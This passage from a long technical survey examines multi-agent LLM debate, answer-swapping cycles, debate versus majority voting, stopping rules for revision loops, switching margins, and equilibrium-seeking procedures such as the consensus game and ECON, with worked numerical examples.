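In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent calculated a total of 225 gems, and the second calculated the correct total, 595. After they read each other's solutions, the first agent changed its answer to 560 and the second kept 595. After another exchange, both answered 595.

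Du and colleagues noted that debate is not guaranteed to converge, but their agents almost always ended in agreement. Instructions that made the agents less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. With three agents and two rounds, debate solved 81.8 per cent of arithmetic problems, compared with 69 per cent for a majority vote among independent answers. On school word problems, debate solved 85 per cent and the majority vote 81 per cent.

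### Two agents that swap answers

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, describe debates in which two agents keep swapping answers. In one example, the agents had to work out the age of Brandon's phone, which is four times as old as Ben's. Ben's phone is twice as old as Suzy's, which is 1 year old. The first agent answered 12 and the second answered 8, which is correct. Each then wrote that it agreed with the other, so the first switched to 8 and the second to 12.

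If both agents always adopt the other's last answer, they never stop.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |

The published example contains only the first of these swaps. Its second round repeats the first round's answers, although the paper labels it another exchange.

The agents cycle because they revise their answers at the same time, like two people who keep blocking each other in a corridor. The rule has two fixed points, since neither agent would change its answer if both answered 8 or both answered 12. This differs from decision instability, in which there is no option the system would keep after choosing it.

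The swapping stops immediately if the agents take turns. If agent 1 moves first, it adopts agent 2's answer, 8, and agent 2 then has nothing to change. If agent 2 moves first, both settle on 12. The order therefore determines whether they agree on the right answer.

Inertia, where each agent sometimes keeps its own answer, can also bring two agents to agreement. Suppose one answers 8 and the other 12, and one of them is right. In each round, each agent keeps its own answer with probability 0.5 and otherwise adopts the other's. They agree if exactly one keeps its answer, which has a probability of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 in each round. The chance that they still disagree after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Even if each agent keeps its answer only one time in ten, that chance is about 14 per cent. But the agents are equally likely to agree on 8 or on 12, so on average half their answers are right both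 before and after the debate.

A third agent ends the swapping if all three adopt the majority answer from the last round. With two possible answers, three agents always have a majority, so they agree after one round. If each agent instead copies only the next one in a ring, the answers can keep changing. Answers of 8, 12 and 12 become 12, 12 and 8, then 12, 8 and 12, then 8, 12 and 12 again.

Liu and colleagues tested two agents, a Llama and a Qwen model, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The agents agreed from the start on 80.1 per cent of questions and reached agreement by debating on another 14.3 per cent. The system sent the remaining 5.6 per cent to a vote among further agents, which it did after two swaps in a row, a deadlock, or the last permitted round. Two successive swaps can therefore have occurred on at most 5.6 per cent of all questions, or 28 per cent of those on which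 the agents first disagreed. The prompt told the agents to change an answer only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning, so swaps might be more common without that instruction.

### Why debate may leave beliefs unchanged

In the example with inertia, debate produced agreement without making the agents more accurate on average. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for a more general model of debate.

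An agent's belief can be modeled as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. Each agent then adds all five answers to its counts. If three of the five are right, the new counts are 6 and 4, and the probability stays at 0.6. If all five are right, it rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. On average three are right, so the expected probability after the round is still 0.6.

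A sequence of random quantities with this property is called a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall with each bet but has an expected change of zero.

The theorem requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Three agents in a line may not, because the middle agent reads more answers than the two at the ends. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) deliberately gives the agents unequal roles, with one as the leader and the others as its supporters. It also cites a rival theorem, in which debate that begins from a correct answer converges to the truth.

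The counting rule matters even more than who reads whom, because it gives a right answer with a sound proof the same weight as a wrong answer with a bad one. People usually defend debate by arguing that good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, but the model excludes this possibility. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents only count answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether real agents also weigh the arguments.

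The theorem is about each agent's belief, and the final vote can still become less accurate after an exchange. In the example, a majority vote among the five initial answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one exchange, all five agents hold the same belief, which may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and a vote among their new answers is right 66.7 per cent of the time. The exchange has made the agents more likely to be right or wrong together, so the vote corrects fewer mistakes.

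### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues tested three forms of debate with five agents on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99 per cent and the form of debate with the best average scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4 per cent and voting 73.2. For Llama, voting leads by about two points even without arithmetic. Tests on a larger Qwen model and on GPT-4 also found little difference between debate and voting.

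These results conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that debate clearly beat voting. One reason for the conflict may be the way a program finds the final answer in a long response. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier extraction method on school mathematics, debate scored 75.3 per cent and voting 67 per cent. When they told agents to write the answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94 per cent and debate 88.7 per cent. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from debate making answers easier for the program to find.

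Choi and colleagues also checked the martingale prediction by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. It barely changed on most benchmarks, but Qwen's fell steadily on formal logic, from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. The series also seems to begin after the first exchange, because a single Qwen agent solved 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic questions but the average in round 1 was 54 per cent. If so, the largest change was a drop in accuracy that happened before the series began.

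Some of that loss may come from unfinished responses. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that the 512-token limit in this protocol cut off 28 to 50 per cent of a newer Qwen model's responses before the final answer. They raised the limit to 2,048 tokens for their own experiments.

### Groups that start with a shared error

Voting works well when wrong answers are scattered, but it fails when most agents make the same mistake. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested whether discussion can correct these shared mistakes. Groups of 6 to 24 agents answered multiple-choice questions independently, then revised their answers three times. Before each revision, the agents saw how many peers had chosen each option, but not the peers' arguments. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which draws out common misconceptions, and ARC, which covers school science.

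| Share of groups whose final consensus was right | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents right at the start | 71–100% | 94–100% |
| Most agents wrong at the start | 0–32% | 0–36% |

The threshold depends on how many of the wrong agents choose the same answer. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, and let μ be the share of the wrong agents that choose the most common wrong answer. The right answer leads if p is greater than μ(1 − p), or equivalently if p is greater than μ / (1 + μ). If every wrong agent chose the same answer, the threshold would be one half. Hu measured an average μ of 0.61, which puts the threshold at 0.38. After a small adjustment for confidence, the predicted thresholds for four models were between 0.36 and 0.39, close to where the groups' outcomes changed.

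The groups in this experiment rarely recovered from a bad start. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference, and a correct minority facing a wrong majority lost 71 to 100 per cent of the time. The contrast in the table doesn't show that discussion made the groups less accurate, because a vote on the initial answers would also usually be right in the first row and wrong in the second.

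Hu also explains why it's hard to block only the harmful revisions. A revision is harmful exactly when it replaces a right answer, so a filter has to judge whether the model's original answer was right. Hu measured how often various internal and stated signs of confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The best signs did so 64 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A simulation suggested that a filter would need to do so about 96 per cent of the time to prevent most of the wrong consensus.

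Because the agents saw no arguments, these results apply most directly to conformity. Du and colleagues reported debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which could never happen if agents always followed the majority. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, a group can recover this way by luck, because each agent keeps some belief in the right answer. With the counts used earlier, a vote taken just after five wrong answers would still be right about 16 per cent of the time. The debates therefore suggest, but don't prove, that agents sometimes expose an error or prompt a fresh calculation.

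### What happens from round to round

Batra and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether debates settle. Three copies of a model debated 600 questions for twelve rounds. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer just as often without seeing the others' answers.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no change after turn 1, with debate | 90% | 70% | 88% |
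| Same, without contact | 80% | 14% | 67% |
| Initially split groups unanimous at the end, with debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Same, without contact | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Llama agents working alone kept changing answers in most groups, as models often do when repeatedly asked to reconsider, but debate, in which they read one another's answers, stopped most of these changes. At most about 6 per cent of the initially split groups still disagreed at the end, so lasting cycles of disagreement must have been rare. However, three agents that all read one another's answers usually have a majority to follow, so this design is less likely to produce swaps than a debate between two.

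The agents also agreed on wrong answers more often. Batra and colleagues measured this in three-round debates, using only questions that had fixed options and a reference answer and on which every agent's first and final answers were readable. All three agents ended with the same wrong answer on a share of questions 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than without contact. Accuracy was still slightly higher than that of a vote on the initial answers, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for Llama. Wrong agreement can increase without reducing accuracy because debate often turns a two-to-one vote for a wrong answer into a unanimous one. The vote was already wrong, but the change removes the disagreement that might have warned a user.

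When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group adopted the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. Many agents seem to have changed their answers before working through the problem again. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after the agents had read the other responses but before they had written any reasoning. In 48 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the agent already favoured the answer it would switch to. Without contact with the other agents, the figure was 13 to 35 per cent.

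Other experiments found less stability. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that one round of standard debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4 to 15.2 per cent on one dataset and from 5.6 to 14.2 per cent on a harder one. A single round can't show whether the models would have agreed later. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes earlier studies in which agreement usually formed within two or three rounds, while accuracy could become volatile if debate continued. Together, the studies give much stronger evidence for early agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer, than for cycles that go on indefinitely.

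### When debate improves the answer

The example of two agents with inertia suggests that debate can favour the right answer if agents are more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose the agent with the right answer keeps it with probability 0.9 in each round, while the agent with the wrong answer keeps it with probability 0.5. In any round, they agree on the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and on the wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so they end up right nine times out of ten. If both agents kept their answers with probability 0.9, they would take longer to agree and would be equally likely to settle on either answer.

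Choi and colleagues created such an advantage artificially by preventing agents from changing a right answer once they had given it. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent. A developer can't do this without already knowing the answers. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, raised accuracy in two-round debates from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the 76.9 per cent from voting without debate.

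Debate seems to help most when questions are hard for the model but not beyond its ability. Nilayam and colleagues ran five-round debates among three agents and compared accuracy in the first and last rounds. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 per cent on competition mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 68.6 to 74.1 per cent on graduate-level science. A very small Llama model's accuracy fell from 42 to 33 per cent on school arithmetic. These comparisons don't include a vote among independent answers, so they don't separate the effect of seeing other agents' answers from the effect of making extra attempts.

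In the mathematics debates, 84 per cent of GPT-4.1's changes led to a wrong answer, yet its accuracy rose. Most of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which did not lower accuracy, and the other 16 per cent of changes produced right answers. The share of changes that end in a wrong answer is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it separates changes to right answers from changes to wrong ones. Batra and colleagues' comparison, which does include an initial vote, also suggests that the gains are in hard reasoning. Qwen gained 15 points over the vote on mathematical and technical problems, but on other kinds of question it either matched the vote or did worse.

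Requiring agents to give reasons can prevent the loss of consensus seen in standard debate. In *The Consistency Illusion*, when agents had to give a reason for each claim, only 0.4 per cent of questions on either dataset lacked a majority after debate, although agreement alone doesn't establish that the answers were right.

The evidence on mixing models is less consistent. Liu and colleagues' system scored 86.3 per cent on MMLU with two different models and 82.8 per cent when all the agents ran the same model. Hu's mixed groups scored 60 to 66 per cent on TruthfulQA, below the 71 to 77 per cent of their best member. This could be because Liu and colleagues' system accepted an answer immediately if the two models agreed before any discussion, whereas Hu's agents saw only a count of votes, which gave weak members as much influence as strong ones.

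Liu and colleagues' figures also suggest that agreement between models is a better sign of a correct answer before a debate than after it. When their two models agreed independently, the answer was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when they agreed only after debating. The second group contained harder questions, so debate may not have caused the difference, but a user who sees only the final agreement can't tell whether the models agreed before debating.

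## Rules for stopping and procedures that seek an equilibrium

A developer who runs a revision loop, with one model or several, needs a stopping rule to determine when the loop ends and which version to keep. Another round is worth running only if the expected improvement justifies the resources it uses, but someone has to estimate that improvement before seeing it.

### The value of another round

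An agent can treat its own thinking as something to choose. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to Matheson's 1968 work. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it for board-game programs, which must decide which lines of play to examine before they move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent takes a given step of thought and then continues optimally, minus the cost of those steps. When no step has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and takes the action that currently looks best.

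Suppose a right answer scores 10 points, a wrong one scores zero, and each round of self-checking deducts 0.25 points. A model starts at 80 per cent accuracy, and each round corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and changes 2 per cent of its right ones to wrong ones. The first round should raise accuracy by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.044, which adds 0.44 points to the expected score before the deduction.

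| Round | Accuracy before | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 87.4% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The model should stop after two rounds. More rounds would bring its accuracy close to 94 per cent, but the gain from each would be too small to justify running it.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald simplified the calculation by valuing each step as if it were the last. Their program beat a standard search program at Othello while examining fewer positions, but they also showed that the assumption fails in general.

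The simplified rule can end a loop too early. Suppose a writer's current draft is better than a rival draft with probability 0.8, and an independent review identifies the better draft 75 per cent of the time. One unfavourable review lowers the probability to 0.57, so the writer keeps the current draft whatever the result, and a single review has no value. Two unfavourable reviews lower it to 0.31, so the writer switches. If choosing the better draft is worth 10 points and each review subtracts 0.25 points, planning for up to two reviews adds about 0.63 points on average and subtracts only about 0.34, because the writer needs the second review only when the first is unfavourable.

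Poor estimates do more damage. In the self-checking example, a model that wrongly estimated its accuracy at 95 per cent would calculate that a round lowers accuracy, and it would stop at once. A model that underestimated how often it spoils right answers could continue when it should stop. If the true rate were 8 per cent instead of 2, the first round would lower accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while the model would predict a gain of 4.4. Models are poorly placed to estimate these rates because they can't count errors they fail to detect. A developer can measure the rates on questions with known answers, but they may differ on other tasks.

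Further rounds of revision can also stop helping while the answer is still wrong. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked models to work out what a compression program would do to a text without running it, and then to recover the original exactly. Reflecting on their answers helped the models a little in the first round and hardly at all afterwards, and they still failed on very simple compression methods. Ending the loop at that point is sensible, but the developer should then try something different, such as running the program. Maveli and colleagues cite Olausson and others, who found that models gain little from repairing their own code unless they can see what happens when it runs.

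### What stopping rules detect and miss

Few loops calculate the value of a round. Most use a simpler signal.

| Rule | When the loop stops | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | At a preset limit | Whether the output is good or still changing |
| Small edits | Successive versions are almost identical | A one-word change of meaning, or slow drift |
| Unchanged answers | The same answer comes back several times | A persistent error, or a chance run of matches |
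| Repeated states | An earlier state returns exactly | A cycle in fresh wording |
| Outside verification | The output passes a test or proof check | Faults that the test doesn't cover |
| Statistical stability | Scores or answers fit a settled pattern | Agreement on a wrong answer |

A fixed limit is crude, but the other rules need one as a backup because any of them may never trigger. The small-edit rule that Wu and colleagues proposed would have ended most of their ten-round runs within the first few rounds. Their judge scored only the original, the first revision and the tenth, so the loss in quality from stopping earlier is unknown.

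Unchanged answers can be weak evidence even of stability. A model that picks between two answers at random, with equal probability, will give the same one three times in a row after seven answers on average. A loop that stops after three identical answers in a row would then return a random answer that looks settled.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues tried a looser version of this rule on longer documents. GPT-5 answered the same request repeatedly, without seeing its earlier answers, until two successive answers scored at least 0.85 for similarity or it had answered five times. On one project-planning task, GPT-5 judged the last answer better than the first in 75 of 100 runs. Repeating the request added no information, so the procedure could help only by selecting a more typical answer. GPT-5 wrote the answers, scored their similarity and judged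 the result, which Freeman and colleagues acknowledge could be circular approval. Another method in the same tests, adding structured data about the relevant devices to the prompt, won all 100 of its comparisons.

A program can catch exact cycles by storing a fingerprint of every state and comparing each new state with the list. In a loop without randomness, one repeat proves that the loop will never reach anything new, provided the state includes everything that influences the next round. This check catches a loop that alternates between drafts A and B as soon as A returns, whereas a rule that stops when the answer is unchanged would miss it because no two successive drafts match. The program then needs another way to choose between A and B, such as running the same tests on both. Comparing answers, or the behaviour of generated programs, rather than exact wording also catches some of the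 cycles that random changes of wording would hide.

Outside verification checks the quality of the output, whereas the other rules track how the output changes between rounds. It can end a loop after one round if the draft passes, and it can reject a text that hasn't changed for ten rounds. But it can't make a model improve its draft. In Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks, many models kept returning the same faulty text even after a program had listed every fault.

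### Statistical tests for debates

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round of debate, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. Two probability distributions, fitted in advance, describe the scores to expect when the agents have usefully converged and when they haven't. The program divides the probability density of the score under the first distribution by its density under the second, takes the natural logarithm and adds the result to a running total. With target error rates of 5 per cent, it stops the debate and reports useful convergence if the total reaches 2.94, or no useful convergence if it reaches −2.94. Otherwise it stops after eight rounds.

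In Morandi's worked example, scores average 0.67 when the debate is converging usefully and 0.37 when it is not. A single score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, which is enough to end the debate. A score of 0.6 adds only about 0.9, so it would take four such rounds to end it.

Morandi tested the method on 200 school arithmetic problems and 200 exam questions, with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents.

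| | Arithmetic: accuracy | Model calls | Exam questions: accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4 | 94.2% | 32 |

On arithmetic, the test cut the number of calls by almost three quarters, and the two-point loss of accuracy could be due to chance. On the exam questions, it more than doubled the number of calls because 99.5 per cent of the debates ran to the limit. The judge's score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.93 when the agents ended with the right answer and 0.95 when they ended with a wrong one. Morandi regards this as a useful warning, since a developer who fits the distributions first can see that they overlap and avoid the extra calls.

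The comparison with a single vote is less favourable, because skipping the debate used the fewest resources on both sets. The fitted distributions also rest on very little data. Morandi used 40 questions per subject, and at 99 per cent accuracy, 40 arithmetic problems would produce fewer than one wrong answer on average.

The test looked much better than simpler rules in simulations. In 98.3 per cent of cases it correctly identified whether the agents had converged, after 2.4 rounds on average. Stopping at the first score of 0.85 or more was right in 79.5 per cent of cases, and stopping when two successive scores were within 0.05 of each other was right in 50.1 per cent, no better than chance. But each simulated score was drawn independently from one of two distributions, and the test was given both in advance. Two successive draws can be close together under either distribution, so an unchanged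 score was bound to be uninformative in the simulation.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, look for stability across a whole set of questions. Seven copies of a model judge each question, then debate for up to ten rounds. After each round, a program counts how many of the seven are right on each question, fits a smooth distribution to the counts, and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for that round and the previous one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The debate stops once the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The two-round requirement matters because Gemini 2.0 Flash's debates on one dataset dropped below the threshold by the third round, rose again and settled only from the sixth.

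Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the debates stopped after 2 to 8 rounds (5.1 on average) and lost between 0 and 1.03 points of accuracy compared with ten rounds of debate. Ten rounds isn't always a good standard. For Llama 3.1 8B on the BIG-Bench reasoning tasks, accuracy was 81.8 per cent with a vote before any debate, 74.0 after ten rounds and 73.7 with the early stop.

The method can't decide when to stop on a new question, because counting how many judges are right requires knowing the correct answer. A developer could still use it on old questions with known answers to choose a round limit for new ones. The distribution can also stay the same while answers change, if as many questions go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In Hu and colleagues' debates, the judges were soon either nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, and both outcomes are stable. Pitre, Srivastava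 and colleagues warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that measuring consensus can miss agents that defer to one another, a single agent that dominates, and agreement that comes too early.

### Switching margins

If a judge's scores are noisy, a loop can keep replacing one draft with another that is no better. With a switching margin, a new draft replaces the current one only if it scores higher by a minimum amount.

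Suppose two drafts are equally good and a judge rescores both in every round, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the loop switches whenever the challenger scores higher, it will switch about 10 times in 20 rounds on average. With a margin of 2, the challenger has to lead by 1.41 standard deviations, which happens about 8 per cent of the time, so the loop would switch between one and two times on average.

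The margin also blocks improvements. A challenger that is truly better by 1 wins 76 per cent of the time without a margin but only 24 per cent of the time with a margin of 2. This matters less if the judge compares the same two drafts in every round. The better draft then takes about four rounds on average to win, and it is rarely replaced afterwards, because the worse draft wins by 2 or more only 1.7 per cent of the time. In the long run the loop holds the better draft 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent without a margin. Most revision loops, however, discard a rejected draft, so they would lose the improvement about three times in four.

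More scores per draft reduce this conflict.

| Scores averaged for each draft | Margin | Switches between equal drafts | Accepts a draft better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8% | 24% |
| 4 | 1 | 8% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8% | 92% |

Keeping the current draft's old score instead of scoring it again saves money, but it favours drafts that scored too high by chance. If scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score among ten equally good drafts is on average about 1.5 above their true quality. A new draft that is better by 1 would beat that score only about 32 per cent of the time. The loop then seems to have reached its best version because the stored score is too high.

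### Averaging and damping

A stopping rule ends the revision loop at whatever decision the system has reached. A developer can instead change how the system revises its decisions, so that it approaches an equilibrium, where further revision would leave the decision unchanged.

The park forecasts from the earlier example alternate between 60 and 0 visitors because each forecast repeats the last attendance, and each additional visitor in the forecast keeps one real visitor away. If the app instead forecasts the average of all past attendances, the forecast settles at 30. The first forecast, 60, leaves the park empty, so the second is 0 and 60 people come. The third is the average of 0 and 60, which is 30, and 30 people come, so the average no longer changes. Damping, in which the app moves only half of the way from its last forecast to the last attendance, is even quicker here because it goes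 straight from 60 to 30.

Neither method applies directly to a text, but a developer can sometimes damp the request by asking for only part of the correction. Suppose a model adds or removes twice as many words as requested. A draft that is 20 words too long becomes 20 too short, then 20 too long again. Requesting half the correction ends the cycle at once. Halving the request would worsen the error in a model that already changes too little, so the developer must first measure how much the model changes for a given request.

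### The consensus game

Language models assign probabilities to possible answers even when they return only one, and a procedure can average and damp those probabilities. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used this to reconcile two ways of questioning the same model. A model may give the highest probability to one city when asked where Barack Obama was born, but to another when asked whether each city is correct.

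Jacob and colleagues treat the two uses of the model as players, a generator and a discriminator. A coin toss selects the word "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the word. The generator then picks an answer from a fixed list. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the word. Both players score 1 if the guess is right.

The players can score perfectly without telling the truth. If the generator says "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and the discriminator interprets the answers the same way, neither can gain by changing alone, so the false code is a Nash equilibrium. To avoid such outcomes, Jacob and colleagues' four-step procedure penalizes moving away from the model's original probabilities.

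1. The program turns the model's original probabilities into a starting policy for each player.
2. Each player averages the other's probabilities over all the rounds so far.
3. Each player gives more weight to choices that do well against that average, with a pull back towards its own starting policy.
4. After 5,000 rounds, the program ranks the answers by the players' final probabilities.

In the third step, the generator's new probability for an answer is proportional to

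exp[(Q + λ log π₁) / (1/(ηt) + λ)],

where Q is half the average probability that the discriminator has given to the right word after that answer, π₁ is the generator's starting probability, t is the round, and λ and η set the strength of the pull and the speed of learning. The discriminator follows the same rule. The program makes no new calls to the model, and the 5,000 rounds take about a fifth of a second.

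Suppose the generator, when asked for a correct answer, starts with probability 0.6 on Nairobi and 0.4 on Honolulu, and reverses these when asked for an incorrect one. The discriminator starts by calling Honolulu correct with probability 0.8 and Nairobi with probability 0.2. With Jacob and colleagues' settings, where λ and η are both 0.1, the players end with about 99 per cent on Honolulu as the correct answer. If the generator instead favoured Nairobi with probability 0.8 and the discriminator favoured Honolulu with only 0.6, they would end with about 99 per cent on Nairobi. The players settle on whichever answer was more strongly favoured at the start, whether or not it is true, and with much more confidence than either starting opinion justified.

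The experiments used small models from 2023. These are the results for LLaMA-13B.

| Test | Generator alone | Adjusted generator | Discriminator alone | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High (reading) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

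The adjusted generator compares an answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. On ARC-Challenge, this adjustment accounts for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained, before the players make any moves. On the last test, the players' consensus was 8 points less accurate than the discriminator alone. On school arithmetic, the game scored 23.0 per cent and a simple majority vote scored 22.5 per cent.

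*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) examines how many equilibria such games have. In its version, the players succeed when they rank the candidate answers in the same order. Any shared order is therefore an equilibrium, so a game with four candidates has 24 equilibria, and in some of them poor answers pass verification. The procedure stops when the two orders match and the players' probabilities differ by less than a set amount. Both conditions measure only agreement, so the correctness of the result still depends on the starting policies.

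### Debate as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exchange of arguments with training. Its system, ECON, is designed to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response given its beliefs about the other players, whose information it can't see.

A coordinating model writes a short strategy for the question without giving an answer. Three other models follow the strategy independently, and the coordinator combines their answers. A small network attached to each of the three models sets that model's temperature and repetition penalty. Training rewards each model for agreeing with the coordinator's final output, performing well on the task and contributing to the group. Training ends when the final output and the training error have almost stopped changing and the average reward is high enough.

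The players' moves in this game are therefore settings for generating text. At equilibrium, no model could raise its expected reward by changing its temperature or repetition penalty while the others kept theirs, but a model could still have a better argument. Training can also end without reaching an equilibrium, because the stopping conditions don't test whether each model could gain by changing its settings alone.

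The proof that an equilibrium exists uses a fixed-point theorem and assumes continuous rewards of a suitable shape. Xie and colleagues also derive a bound on regret that grows in proportion to √T over T steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. The derivation assumes that training errors shrink in proportion to 1/√t, and it does not guarantee that a real training run has settled by the time it stops.

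ECON used 21.4 per cent fewer tokens on average than three rounds of debate. With Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 81.5 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 71.6 for debate, and 92.7 per cent on school arithmetic, compared with 86.3. The abstract reports an average gain of 11.2 per cent over other multi-model systems, but in the detailed results that is the gain over a method that searches through lines of reasoning. The gain over rStar, which Xie and colleagues class as a multi-model system, is 6.4 per cent.

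The equilibrium's share of the gain is uncertain. Without the coordinator's strategy, the mathematics score fell to 71.4 per cent, about the same as the score for debate. Letting the models see one another's answers raised performance by 1.1 per cent and token use by 42.4 per cent, so exchanging messages seems to add little once there is a good coordinator.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Voting and switching margins are suited to instability caused by random noise. They do little when a model edits because its prompt tells it to. In that case, the prompt needs to offer "no change" as a full option. A margin breaks a cycle of preferences only if one of its steps is smaller than the margin, and it then also blocks real improvements of that size. Giving each option a fixed score removes the cycle altogether. When a memorised answer competes with a calculated one, as 48 did with 24, voting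 returns whichever answer the model writes more often, so a calculator is a better remedy.

When a choice is truly unstable, a stopping rule only selects the option the agent holds when the rule takes effect. If the man in Damascus changes his mind every hour and has to leave at six, he goes to whichever city he favors at six. A fixed limit also makes him easy to predict. If he reverses his decision in every round and stops after ten, he ends with the city he started with, so Death needs to know only his first choice and his rule. Requiring the other city to look better by a set margin before he switches doesn't help either. When predictions are right nine times out of ten, the other city looks better by 8 once he has settled, so a margin below 8 won't stop him from switching, and one above 8 keeps him in whichever city he settled on first.

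Commitment means settling on an option and refusing to reconsider it. This avoids further deliberation, which can be decisive if Death's sister kills anyone who stays undecided. It doesn't improve the man's chances against Death, who also predicts the commitment. Commitment helps when the predictor rewards the option the agent has committed to. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a policy of always taking one box earns 10, compared with 5 for always taking both. The agent has to adopt the policy before the prediction and keep to it afterwards, even though taking both boxes would then earn 5 more.

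Randomising helps against a predictor who knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the man tosses a fair coin to choose between the two cities, he has a 50 per cent chance of survival, compared with 10 per cent if he makes a firm choice and Death predicts it correctly nine times out of ten. Suppose Death also foresees the result of the toss with probability q and otherwise has to guess. The man then survives with probability (1 − q)/2, so randomising is better than a firm choice only if q is below 0.8.

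For an AI system, q depends on how the system makes the draw. A model at zero temperature makes no random choice. Many programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who has the code, the input and the seed can run the program in advance and learn the result. To keep the outcome hidden, the system has to make the draw after the prediction is fixed, from a source that the predictor can't copy.

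Randomisation can also lead to an equilibrium that is worse than necessary. In the earlier case, two copies of a coding agent waste their work if they pick the same one of two tasks. If each picks at random with even odds, neither can do better by changing its own probabilities, but they still pick the same task half the time. If they share a seed as well as an input, they pick the same task every time. A developer can instead number the copies and assign the first task to copy 1 and the second to copy 2, which is also an equilibrium and wastes no work.
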